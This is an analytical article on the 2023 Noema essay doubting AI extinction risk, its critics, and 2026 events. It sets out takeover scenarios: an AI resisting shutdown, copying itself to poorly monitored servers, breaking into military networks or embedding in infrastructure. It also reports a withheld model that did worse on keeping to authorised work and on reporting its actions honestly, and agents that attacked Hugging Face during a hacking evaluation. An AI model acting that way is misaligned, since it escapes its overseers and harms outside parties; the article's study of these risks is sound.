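# "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" (Noema, 2023) and its critics

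## The essay, the statement it answered, and what it claims

*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* is an essay by four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar. The magazine Noema published it on 18 July 2023. Its thesis is that a superintelligent AI acting on goals of its own is very unlikely to drive humanity extinct, and that the world should not treat this danger as a global priority. The essay is largely an answer to a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, had released seven weeks earlier. The phrase "global priority" comes from that statement.

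### The two open letters of 2023

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* traces warnings of this kind to 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and several AI researchers voiced them. The warnings reached a much wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and two open letters set them out in definite terms the following spring.

The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000 of them, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols,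 which independent experts would audit. The signatories' worries went beyond extinction and loss of control over civilisation to machine-made propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the policies they called for included watermarks for synthetic content and legal liability for harm that AI causes. In September 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

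The second letter was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reproduces. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. A preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes, explained that the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. In the press release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that people were already grappling with.

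That one sentence does not specify how extinction would happen. A signatory might have been thinking of an AI that escapes control, or of a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. Richards and his co-authors answered the first reading, and much of the later argument about their essay depends on that choice.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had already objected to the statement on the day it appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that the greatest risks from a technology usually come from the people who control it. They also took "global priorities" to mean the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces. The Noema essay gives the phrase much the same sense.

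### The authors

Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar belonged to Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. Richards was an associate professor of computer science and neuroscience at McGill University. Lajoie taught mathematics and statistics at the Université de Montréal, and Sridhar taught computer science there. According to the essay's original author note, Agüera y Arcas was a vice president and fellow at Google Research, where he led a group working on basic research and AI infrastructure.

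Bengio, who founded Mila and was its scientific director at the time, signed both letters. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023) reports that, at a press conference on the first letter, he said powerful tools can have harmful uses for which society is not ready, and that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions. He wanted international discussion of the kind that nuclear weapons had received. Given the essay's own connection to Mila, it records a disagreement among close colleagues who all wanted better safeguards but differed over how much priority to give extinction.

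### Terms, and the case for concern

Four terms recur on both sides, and people do not always use them in the same sense.

In the essay, *superintelligence* means an AI that is generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task. Many critics use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more demanding definition, which requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A critic who starts from Bostrom's definition can treat near-irresistible powers of persuasion and planning as part of what superintelligence means, whereas a machine that merely beats most people at most tasks might still fail to outwit a suspicious government.

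A *rogue AI* pursues goals of its own against human interests, as opposed to an AI that people misuse. In a blog post on how such systems might arise, Bengio defined one by its behaviour, as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His definition, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* also gives, covers danger to societies, the species and the biosphere. It requires neither superintelligence nor extinction, so it covers more than the essay sets out to refute.

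In the philosophical literature, *existential risk* covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. The essay deals only with extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses the same narrow sense because most public debate does. This choice is reasonable, but it excludes outcomes such as a world in which AI systems keep people alive but permanently powerless. That would be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, and an argument that AI has reasons to preserve humanity does not rule it out.

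*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share many intermediate ones. An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, has more resources, thinks better and keeps its goals unchanged.

The standard case for concern builds on that thesis. In Swoboda and colleagues' account, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, so a capable AI may pursue something its makers did not intend. When its makers try to correct it or switch it off, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist. An AI able to improve its own design might also pass human ability quickly, because each improvement would make the next one easier, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. A system far enough ahead could foresee and defeat attempts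 to regain control. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains a simpler version without runaway self-improvement, in which people build AI agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them competent enough to gain power, after which AIs mostly control the future.

Neither version depends on evolution, yet Richards and colleagues describe the opposing case mainly in evolutionary terms, as the belief that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. The essay doesn't mention instrumental convergence or the difficulty of specifying goals. Some advocates do use the comparison with species, but neither Bostrom nor Bengio relies chiefly on it.

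### The argument step by step

Richards and colleagues wrote for general readers and did not number their premises. Put in order, the reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI will one day exist.
2. When one species has caused the extinction of another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat. None of these applies to AI as it stands.
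3. AI depends on people for its energy, materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity.
4. That dependence could end, or an AI could gain the physical means to kill, only after a series of large steps such as automating the whole economy or handing over weapons of mass destruction. Each step is a checkpoint, at which people could notice the danger and intervene.
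5. Extinction by a rogue AI is therefore extremely unlikely, and people would know in advance if it were becoming less so.
6. The severity of an outcome does not by itself justify putting it first. Its probability counts too.
7. Money, legislation and attention are finite, so making this risk a global priority would take them from present harms such as surveillance, biased decision systems and manipulation.

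Conclusion: extinction by superintelligent AI should not be a global priority in line with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

The four authors begin by granting, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible. They note that researchers were far from agreed on this, and they doubt that performance on a set of tasks can capture human intelligence at all. Because of this concession, rapid progress in AI does not directly refute their argument, which makes it more robust than many sceptical arguments from 2023.

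Steps 2 and 3 are claims about the present. The authors write "as it stands" in one and "for now" in the other, and they say that a superintelligence might decide people were superfluous if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making all ran without them. In the long run, then, the argument depends mostly on step 4, which concerns whether people would see the change coming and act on it.

The later steps also depend on the earlier ones. Finite attention counts against preparing for extinction only if extinction is improbable. If extinction were likely, step 7 would be a reason to put it ahead of nearly everything else. The essay and its opponents disagree about how improbable it must be. Bengio argues in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that even a small probability should be taken seriously because the harm could be so large. The essay likens this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument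 that one should believe in God because being wrong would mean an infinite loss. The comparison works if the probability is vanishingly small but weakens as the probability rises, and the essay gives no estimate.

### What the authors do not claim

The essay's claim is weaker than its title suggests. Richards and colleagues write that extinction by a rogue superintelligence "is not an impossibility". They accept that AI could accidentally kill many people, "potentially even millions", for example if it were built into autonomous nuclear strike technology. They argue that such a disaster would not require a superintelligence, and that a flawed and rather stupid system is the more likely cause.

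They do not want research on existential risk to stop, either. They expect some of it to pay off soon, especially work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour that nobody programmed. They think most of those raising the alarm are sincere. But they criticise AI safety researchers for public declarations that had side effects the researchers had not considered, and many in AI ethics for dismissing progress in AI altogether.

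In September 2023 the three Mila researchers explained their position further in an interview. The interviewer, Olivier Coutu (2023), wrote it up as *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* on LessWrong, a forum where many readers take existential risk seriously. The researchers preferred the term "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk". Sridhar had met people who began by describing an AI with its own goals and then, when pressed, switched to a human organisation using a powerful AI. Lajoie complained that when he doubted extinction, others would bring up lesser but serious harms and imply that he was denying those as well.

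The preferred term settles who the culprit is. It is looser than the essay about the outcome, since a takeover need not kill everyone.

Richards told Coutu that he was glad to see people working on the risk, holding conferences about it and even receiving funding for it. He opposed making it a global priority in the sense that global warming is one, with every government paying large sums and every researcher obliged to think about it. He would have supported the May statement if it had said only that researchers need to consider extinction from AI. This narrow difference suggests that part of the disagreement was over the words "global priority". The rest was about evidence. Richards compared knowledge about AI risk to climate science in the 1970s, before the data were clear, and said he would make AI safety a priority if it came to resemble climate science around 2000. He did not describe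 what finding would meet that standard.

He was also wary of putting probabilities on any of this. He argued that polling experts about AI is like polling palaeontologists about the colour of an extinct dinosaur, because the average looks like knowledge even though no one has the evidence. This is a strong objection to precise estimates, but it is also a problem for the essay's own "extremely unlikely", which is an estimate too. Someone with no evidence about an outcome could not call it extremely unlikely.

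### Reception

The authors also published a shorter version in The Economist. Few people have replied directly to either version. The earliest reply found is a point-by-point rebuttal that an undergraduate in mathematics and philosophy at Dartmouth College posted on LessWrong eight days after the Noema essay. The student disclaimed any expertise in AI, but argued that calling existential risk a distraction presupposes that it is improbable, which the essay had not established. Coutu interviewed the three Mila researchers in September and posted the write-up in October, more to understand them than to refute them.

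The most careful treatment is the philosophical paper already mentioned, which Swoboda and colleagues released as a preprint in January 2025 and published in final form that November. They use the essay as their fullest example of what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, alongside remarks by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and they judge the argument unconvincing. There are two reasons to treat their verdict with caution. They say they are reconstructing a line of thought and do not attribute its premises to any particular person, so a flaw in their version may not be a flaw in the essay. Also, one of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Their separate chapter on distraction draws on other writers, including the editors of Nature and the AI ethics researcher Timnit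 Gebru, and replies to the essay only where the arguments coincide.

Searches on the essay's title turned up no direct answer from a prominent proponent of the opposing view. Bengio, the obvious person to write one, did reply to sceptics in general, and his *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* mentions many debates with his friend Yann LeCun, another well-known sceptic.

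## Whether a superintelligent AI would have reason to eliminate humans

Richards and colleagues grant superintelligence only for the sake of argument, and they call even defining it a fraught exercise. The essay does not develop this doubt, but Richards had discussed it at more length in 2022 on Michaël Trazzi's podcast The Inside View. The careful replies to that interview address an argument that Richards made alone and that the essay does not repeat.

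### Generality and the no free lunch theorem

Richards started from the no free lunch theorem, a result in machine learning from the 1990s. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates it in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (2022) with a table that someone has secretly filled in by rolling a die. In a smaller version, someone flips a coin to fill in three entries and shows a learner the first two. Two of the eight possible tables fit what the learner has seen, one ending in heads and one in tails. Both are equally likely, so no method of guessing the third entry beats chance. David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that every learning algorithm gets exactly half of the unseen cases right on average across all possible yes-or-no classification problems.

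The theorem implies that no AI can be good at every possible task, but that includes bizarre tasks nobody cares about. Richards acknowledged that a wide range of ability is possible, since humans already have it. He relied on intuition and some evidence to argue that AIs would also specialize among the tasks people do care about. Language models could apply their training to other language tasks, but much less convincingly to unrelated ones. Gato, a DeepMind system trained on hundreds of tasks, still seemed to gain more from training within one domain than from training across all of them. Richards therefore expected separate AIs for scientific discovery, robotics and conversation. He thought an AI that excelled at writing code might produce a successor that wrote better code, but neither would be any better at protein folding. He also doubted that such a system would be good at manipulating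 people or evading their control.

The theorem gives little support to this conclusion because it assumes that every possible pattern is equally likely, which is far from true of the real world. Goldblum and colleagues measure the difference by how far a computer program can compress data. At most one random string in 512 can be compressed by ten or more bits, whereas real datasets compress heavily. A learner that prefers simple patterns can therefore do well on seemingly unrelated problems. When the researchers turned tables of airline delays and click data into images, networks designed for photographs still learned from them.

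In his longer reply, *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), Byrnes argued that the intuition rested on the wrong picture of AI. He thought Richards was imagining a trained model that either has a skill or lacks it. Byrnes imagined an agent that finds it cannot fold proteins and downloads AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, or reads the literature and invents an equivalent. He compared it to the mathematician John von Neumann with a computing cluster, the scientific literature and thirty years to work. Folding proteins and directing traffic have little in common, but designing and building a system to do either job takes much the same ability. An agent that cannot write good advertising copy can train another AI to write it. Richards had compared such an arrangement to a society of specialists and wondered whether it would deserve to be called general intelligence.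 Byrnes was sure it would, though the name hardly matters to whether the system would be dangerous.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, commented on a forum write-up of the interview and agreed with more of it. He accepted that an AI can get better at coding without getting better at anything else. But he thought the case for runaway progress rests on a broader loop, in which more ideas lead to more output, which supports more "people", who have more ideas. He also did not think AI risk depends much on runaway progress, as long as AI systems somehow become far more capable than humanity. He suggested that a coding AI could break into poorly monitored servers and run copies of itself there, and the copies could take their time learning and planning. The AI would need to know that people were watching and would object, but this is much less than it would need to know to manipulate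 them.

The models of 2026 are evidence against the specialisation that Richards expected. A single general-purpose model now writes software, proves theorems and chats about a user's family. Even Penguin Random House's page for *What Is Intelligence?*, a 2025 book by his co-author, describes next-word prediction as seeming to produce general intelligence. Richards was right that ability stays uneven, and dedicated programs still do some jobs better. But a general model can run those programs as tools, much as Byrnes described. It would be unwise to assume that an AI with formidable programming skills will be naive about people.

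### The argument from evolution

The essay's main argument is about why a superintelligence would want to kill anyone. Richards and colleagues think much of the fear comes from a mistaken picture of evolution as a hierarchy of species. They describe species as mutually dependent, with none at the top or bottom, and say that natural selection often favours cooperation between them. They also think that intelligence does not determine which species drives another to extinction. Their example is the Late Devonian, roughly 380 to 360 million years ago, when three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants, died out partly because the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere.

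The science behind this example is credible but unsettled. Algeo and Shen (2023), in *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, favour the explanation that plants' deeper roots broke up rock and sent nutrients to the sea, where algae bloomed and the water lost its oxygen, while the burial of organic carbon cooled the climate. *Linking Mass Extinctions to the Expansion and Radiation of Land Plants* (Geological Society of America, 2022) describes some direct support from ancient lake beds in Greenland, northern Scotland and Orkney, where Matthew Smart and colleagues found pulses of phosphorus alongside traces of early trees at five locations. Two of the pulses coincided with marine extinctions, though all the evidence comes from one region. Lu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive wildfires followed oceanic anoxic events during the Late Devonian*, showed that in rocks from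 Tennessee the surge in fires came after the loss of oxygen, which weakens the alternative explanation that wildfires caused the nutrients to wash into the sea.

*Precisely dating the Frasnian–Famennian boundary* (2018) treats the ultimate cause of the extinction as an open question and lists volcanic activity and impacts among the possible triggers. Algeo has argued for the plant explanation since the 1990s, but he and Shen concede that there is no unambiguous sign of an important new plant group just before the main crisis. Scientific American puts the losses at more than half of all species, which is less definite than the essay's three-quarters. Still, the essay is fair in saying only that the plants are "believed to have been a cause".

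The example shows that a species can be deadly without being clever, but it is awkward for the essay because the plants killed sea life as a side effect of their growth. That is close to what many people fear from an AI that is indifferent to them. Algeo and Shen also describe a nonhuman case of cleverer creatures ending simpler ones, which Richards and colleagues said they did not know of. The leading explanation for the disappearance of the Ediacaran organisms, around 540 million years ago, is the arrival of the first active predators. This case concerns whole groups of animals rather than a single species, and comparing the intelligence of such creatures is a stretch, but the same is true of fish and plants.

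The authors also consider the three ways one species has wiped out another: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They rule out each for present-day AI because people supply its resources, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people control its effect on the climate.

A list of the ways past extinctions happened is weak evidence about how a new kind of agent might cause one. According to Algeo and Shen, people caused extinctions mainly by overexploiting animals for some 50,000 years, as they reached Australia, the Americas and finally New Zealand. For the past 250 years the main cause has been habitat loss, as people converted land to their own uses, and Algeo and Shen expect climate change to wipe out many more species over the next century or two. The ways humans cause extinctions changed with their technology, and someone watching human hunters 20,000 years ago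 would have had no reason to expect ploughs or coal to become causes.

The essay also treats environmental change narrowly, as a matter of carbon emissions. Richards and colleagues note that AI emits very little compared with construction and transport, that its efficiency will probably improve and that it may help to produce clean power. This was a reasonable answer to environmentalists in 2023, but critics worry about a different danger. The Dartmouth student who answered the essay on LessWrong imagined an AI that covers all land with solar panels, harvests the biosphere for computing or re-engineers the planet without regard for consequences. Low emissions from today's data centres do not show whether an AI would take over the land and air that people need. Richards and colleagues have a better reply, that data centres do not build themselves, but this is a separate argument about AI's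 dependence on people.

### Dependence and mutualism

Richards and colleagues' main argument on this question is that AI needs people to supply and maintain it. They write that people are as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to humanity's. They expect mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, to be far more likely than conflict until machines run the whole supply chain.

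This is a good argument about an AI that still needs people. A system that relied on human crews to run the power stations would destroy itself by killing everyone, and anything generally better than humans at reasoning should notice that. This is enough to reject the crudest stories, in which a program exterminates humanity soon after someone switches it on. But the argument assumes that the AI cares about continuing to exist, or about some goal that requires it to.

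The comparison with plants in "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" is less reassuring than intended. People know they could not live without oxygen-producing plants, yet they have cleared forests for farmland and driven plant species extinct. Their dependence gives them a reason to keep only enough plants, of the kinds that serve them. By the same logic, an AI would have a reason to keep enough people, of the kinds it needed. That might be a large number, because chip factories need technicians, who in turn need farmers, doctors and teachers. But the AI's dependence would give it no reason to keep people the supply chain could do without. It also leaves open how the AI would treat the people it kept, since farmers keep enormous numbers of chickens because they are useful and often treat them badly.

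"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" concedes that an AI's dependence on people would protect them only while it lasts. The essay assumes that a superintelligence would have the foresight to see that it needs people, but does not consider that the same foresight might lead it to prepare for a time when it no longer does. An AI that depends on people who can switch it off has a reason to encourage automation, and to be helpful in the meantime. From the outside, this cooperation could look just like lasting mutualism.

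That objection rests on instrumental convergence, which Byrnes illustrates with an AI whose aim is to invent a better solar cell. It would make faster progress with more computing power for its simulations. It could rent some, but that takes money, which it could perhaps steal. This reasoning doesn't depend on rivalry between species or on ill will, so a correct account of evolution doesn't undermine it.

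The dependence argument expects an AI to preserve people for an instrumental reason, that it needs them, so Richards and colleagues cannot easily ignore instrumental reasoning when it favours replacing people. They can fairly object that the solar-cell example shows only theft, which is far short of extinction. The example also supposes an AI that pursues its goal without regard for law or harm, which developers try to prevent. Byrnes replied in 2022 that nobody knew how to guarantee this. The same learning algorithm will master chess or a variant in which the object is to lose, depending on what its makers reward, and no theory could identify a reward that would reliably produce an AI with no wish to exterminate humanity.

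The case for peaceful coexistence need not assume that AI would depend on humans. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. This argument is strongest when both sides are powerful, but a superintelligence might be the only powerful side. Indifference can also harm the weaker side, as when people clear a habitat without any hostility toward the animals in it.

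The Dartmouth student makes a similar point with rhinos, which would rate humans as poorly aligned with their interests if they could. Humans are physically weaker, yet they have brought rhinos to the brink of extinction because they wanted the horns, not out of malice. The student credits intelligence, which gave people the tools to hunt and track rhinos, and thinks that even a 500% advantage would probably not have been enough.

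The rhino example shows that a physically weaker species can endanger a stronger one without wishing it harm. It does not show that greater intelligence generally has this result, and the student agrees with the Noema essay that over most of the history of life it has not. Nor does it show that an AI would want anything from people as hunters want horn. People also start from a much better position with AI, because rhinos did not design or train humans and never controlled the human food supply. But the example is evidence against the idea that being useful keeps a species safe, since rhinos were in danger because they had something people valued. Rhinos survive partly because some people who do not depend on them care whether they exist and decided to protect them.

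### Agüera y Arcas's later work

Agüera y Arcas has since developed mutualism into a general theory, chiefly in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). Its tenth chapter, Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, places AI among what the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called major evolutionary transitions, in which entities that could once reproduce alone come to reproduce only as parts of something larger. The best-known example is the complex cell, which arose when one microbe took in another whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk on the book presents such mergers as central to evolution. In the Long Now Foundation's *What is Intelligence?* (October 2025), Agüera y Arcas suggested that human thought would find a new role much as those ancient microbes did. He wrote about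 the future of intelligence again in an essay for Nature that November.

The 2023 essay bases mutualism on AI's need for people to supply chips and electricity, which automation could end. A merger would be a firmer basis, because if humans and AI became a single unit that could only reproduce together, neither could discard the other. But biologists identify such mergers in retrospect, in the lineages where the partnership lasted. Describing AI as one in advance assumes that the partnership will last, which is the point in dispute.

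The example of mitochondria is also only partly reassuring. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that merged with another cell. The lineage survived, but it lost most of its genes and can no longer live independently. A comparable fate for humanity could well be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense, even though humans would not be extinct.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in Science in March, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike power. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding the economy they served, and the system as a whole was cleverer than he was. They see the same pattern in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1,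 which work through hard problems in something like a debate between several viewpoints. Training that rewards only accuracy makes such debate more common. They foresee eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. To keep order, they propose institutions with defined roles, as in a courtroom, and government and corporate AI systems that audit each other.

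If they are right, one AI is less likely to outwit everybody, and a world of many AIs with different overseers offers more chances to catch one that misbehaves. The objections to the dependence argument remain. Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop", but they do not discuss what would happen if the agents stopped needing people, and they expect most of the minds in this society to be non-biological. A plural intelligence can also be as dangerous to outsiders as a single one. The hunters who reached the Americas lived in many groups, and the mammoths still died out. In this newer picture, people's safety would depend on institutions that someone has to design and maintain, rather than on a superintelligence preserving humanity out of self-interest, as the 2023 essay predicts.

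## Whether people would have warning and could intervene

An AI's need for people would protect them only until machines could do their work. Richards and colleagues accept that this could happen one day, but argue that it would take a long time and that people would see it coming at checkpoints along the way. The warning matters as much as the chance to intervene, because without it people would have little reason to put off preparing.

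### The checkpoints in the essay

The largest checkpoint is a fully automated economy. Before a superintelligence could do without people, machines would have to run its whole supply chain, including laying internet cables and handling logistics. Richards and colleagues treat each major step towards this as a point at which people could stop. Such steps would certainly be hard to miss, because automating a country's ports and mines would involve investors, cause planning disputes and put many people out of work.

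"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" also predicts that robotics will slow the process. Software improves quickly because computing power grows exponentially, copying a program takes almost no time, and computers can do much of the optimising themselves. Robots have to be machined, shipped and repaired, so the essay argues that robotics will probably never advance as fast as AI.

An AI with autonomous control over weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people without automating anything else. But governments would first have to build such systems, and "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" argues that people should do everything they can to stop any government that tries. People can oppose such weapons without believing in superintelligence. The essay also argues that people could intervene as AI's infrastructure grows, because they decide whether to build each data centre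 and supply it with power.

One objection to all of this is that an AI might talk people into building power stations or launching weapons, and so would not need to do either itself. "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" replies that the best protection is to work on the manipulation that already happens, much of it by human scammers using AI. People learn to recognise phishing emails, and software filters many of them out, so the essay recommends investing in similar training and tools against manipulation by AI. It argues that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics is interesting but gives regulators nothing concrete to do.

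This is sensible advice about scams but a weak answer to the objection. Training people to spot phishing reduces it but doesn't end it, and an attacker may need to fool only one person. Someone an AI has persuaded may also see nothing wrong. Having several other checkpoints is less reassuring than it sounds, because they all rely on people recognising a danger and objecting to it, and an AI that was good at persuasion could weaken them all at once.

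### The formal version and its critics

Swoboda and colleagues turned this line of thought into a formal argument, drawing on the essay and two shorter remarks. Pinker had written that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Schmidt had asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them, and then turn off the computers. He has since called AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use. Their paper sets out the argument as follows.

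1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building a superintelligence in the first place, giving up control of the resources it needs, developing a fully automated economy, granting it access to weapons of mass destruction, and being able to shut it down.
3. Whenever people reach a checkpoint, they have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

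Conclusion: people can prevent existential threats from superintelligent AI by making appropriate decisions at these points.

The points about the decision to build and the off switch come from Pinker and Schmidt. Richards and colleagues grant that a superintelligence exists and do not rely on switching it off. The conclusion that people *could* prevent the danger is also too weak for the essay's argument. Houses still burn down even though people can prevent most house fires. To show that extinction is extremely unlikely, Richards and colleagues also need to show that people would act in time.

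Swoboda and colleagues first object that the checkpoints that would come after someone had built a superintelligence would offer little protection. A superintelligence could make a fortune on the financial markets and buy resources with it. It could shape public opinion with persuasive messages or impersonate people with deepfakes. It could break into military networks through flaws nobody else had found, so it would not need anyone to grant it access to weapons. And it could embed itself so deeply in the power grid or the banks that shutting it down would cause chaos, while it kept copies of itself elsewhere.

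Much of this follows because the critics use Bostrom's more demanding definition of superintelligence and explicitly include planning and persuasion in it. "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" starts from a weaker definition and questions whether a superintelligence could overcome the physical obstacles, so a reply can't simply assume that it could.

The powers on the list are also mostly digital, while the essay's main checkpoints are physical. Money from the stock market can pay for a mine, but without capable robots the AI would have to pay people to dig. A hidden copy of a program stops running when nobody maintains the server. An AI that relied on hiring, deceiving or threatening people would still need them alive, so the objection is better support for the claim that an AI could take control than for the claim that it could keep running after exterminating everyone. Such control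 might well be permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe in the wider sense that the essay leaves out.

Their second objection concerns the decision whether to build a superintelligence, which they consider the most promising checkpoint. This checkpoint would work only if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperated to stop anyone from building it, and neither is certain. AI models have developed abilities that their makers did not predict, and tools for examining how a model works can produce explanations that are plausible but wrong. Progress can also come in sudden jumps, so experts might never agree that a particular model was too dangerous. Competing companies would have reasons to play down the risk.

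As evidence, Swoboda and colleagues point out that no lab joined the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter, and that the labs later released more powerful models. Uuk, the co-author from the Future of Life Institute, had a professional interest in how the letter was received, but anyone can check that the labs did not pause.

This objection is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on a superintelligence having unusual abilities. It also applies to the essay's checkpoints, where people would still have to recognise the danger and cooperate.

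### The checkpoints in late 2026

The physical economy still looks much as Richards and colleagues described it, and their forecast on this point has held up well. People work in the mines, crew the ships and run the chip factories, and a large workforce is building the data centres. Robotics has grown at an ordinary industrial pace. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, somewhat more than twice as many as ten years earlier. Over the same decade, the computing power used to train the largest AI models grew many thousandfold. Most of these robots repeat a few movements in a factory designed around them, and are far from being able to maintain a power station unaided.

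Data centres are a less reassuring case. As the essay says, construction on this scale is easy to see and people approve every site. They have kept approving them, which is reasonable, since no single data centre brings extinction noticeably closer and each promises income to somebody. But requiring approval is useful only if people would refuse at some point, and the essay does not identify that point for data centres. The same problem applies to the automated economy, which would arrive through thousands of separate decisions, each with a good commercial reason.

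The essay also has no checkpoint for the automation of AI research itself, which may matter most. AI companies now use their own models to write much of their code and to do a growing share of the research behind the next models. Unlike automated mining, this work happens on a few companies' computers, and outsiders learn about it mainly from what those companies choose to publish. Automating research could also shorten the time between the other checkpoints. For example, AI systems that are better at research might design better control software for robots, though someone would still have to build the robots.

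"The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk" describes a government deliberately building an autonomous weapons system capable of mass destruction. No government is known to have given an AI control of nuclear weapons. But the US military's Maven system uses AI to pick out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence, and American forces have used it in air strikes. This is far from autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, and American policy requires human judgement over the use of force. Still, the person who approves a strike depends more on the software as the number of targets rises and the time to consider each one falls. Control could gradually pass to machines in this way without anyone deciding to hand it over.

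The evidence on AI persuasion is much better now than in 2023. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use particular strategies made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

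These results partly support both sides. Changing someone's opinion on a political question in one conversation is much easier than getting an engineer to help an AI escape, and nothing in the study resembles irresistible manipulation. But the experiment also shows that developers can make a model more persuasive quite cheaply, and that people do not reliably resist it when its claims become less accurate. Since the model persuades mostly by giving information, the obvious defence is to check its claims, but that takes longer than the conversation.

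### Noticing, agreeing and acting

A checkpoint works only if people see a sign of danger, agree on what it means, and act on it. Richards and colleagues mostly discuss whether there would be a sign. Events in 2026 offer some evidence on all three conditions, though none of these events involved a superintelligence or came close to causing extinction.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example in favour of "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk". In September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it kept to authorised work and one of how it reported its actions. ChatGPT users had expected to get the model the following month, according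 to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI therefore had evidence of a problem before release, and it held back its newest product despite heavy commercial pressure.

That is how a checkpoint should work, although OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and made the decision by itself. After withholding a model from customers, the company can still use it internally, where a dangerous model could also do harm.

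The other well-known case went worse. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get past a hacking evaluation, according to an investigation by the research institute METR reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI did not know for about a week that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. An internal alert did not go off until 19 July, and the following day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) gives this timeline in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and quotes OpenAI's admission that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

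In the essay's favor, a week's delay did no lasting damage to humanity, OpenAI says it has since improved its monitoring, and the agents were running on computers that people owned and could switch off. But the incident counts against the assumption that warning signs will be obvious. The signs were in the records of a company that employs some of the world's leading AI experts, and nobody there understood them in time. A group of misbehaving programs may look like ordinary network traffic, which makes it harder to notice from the outside than an automated port.

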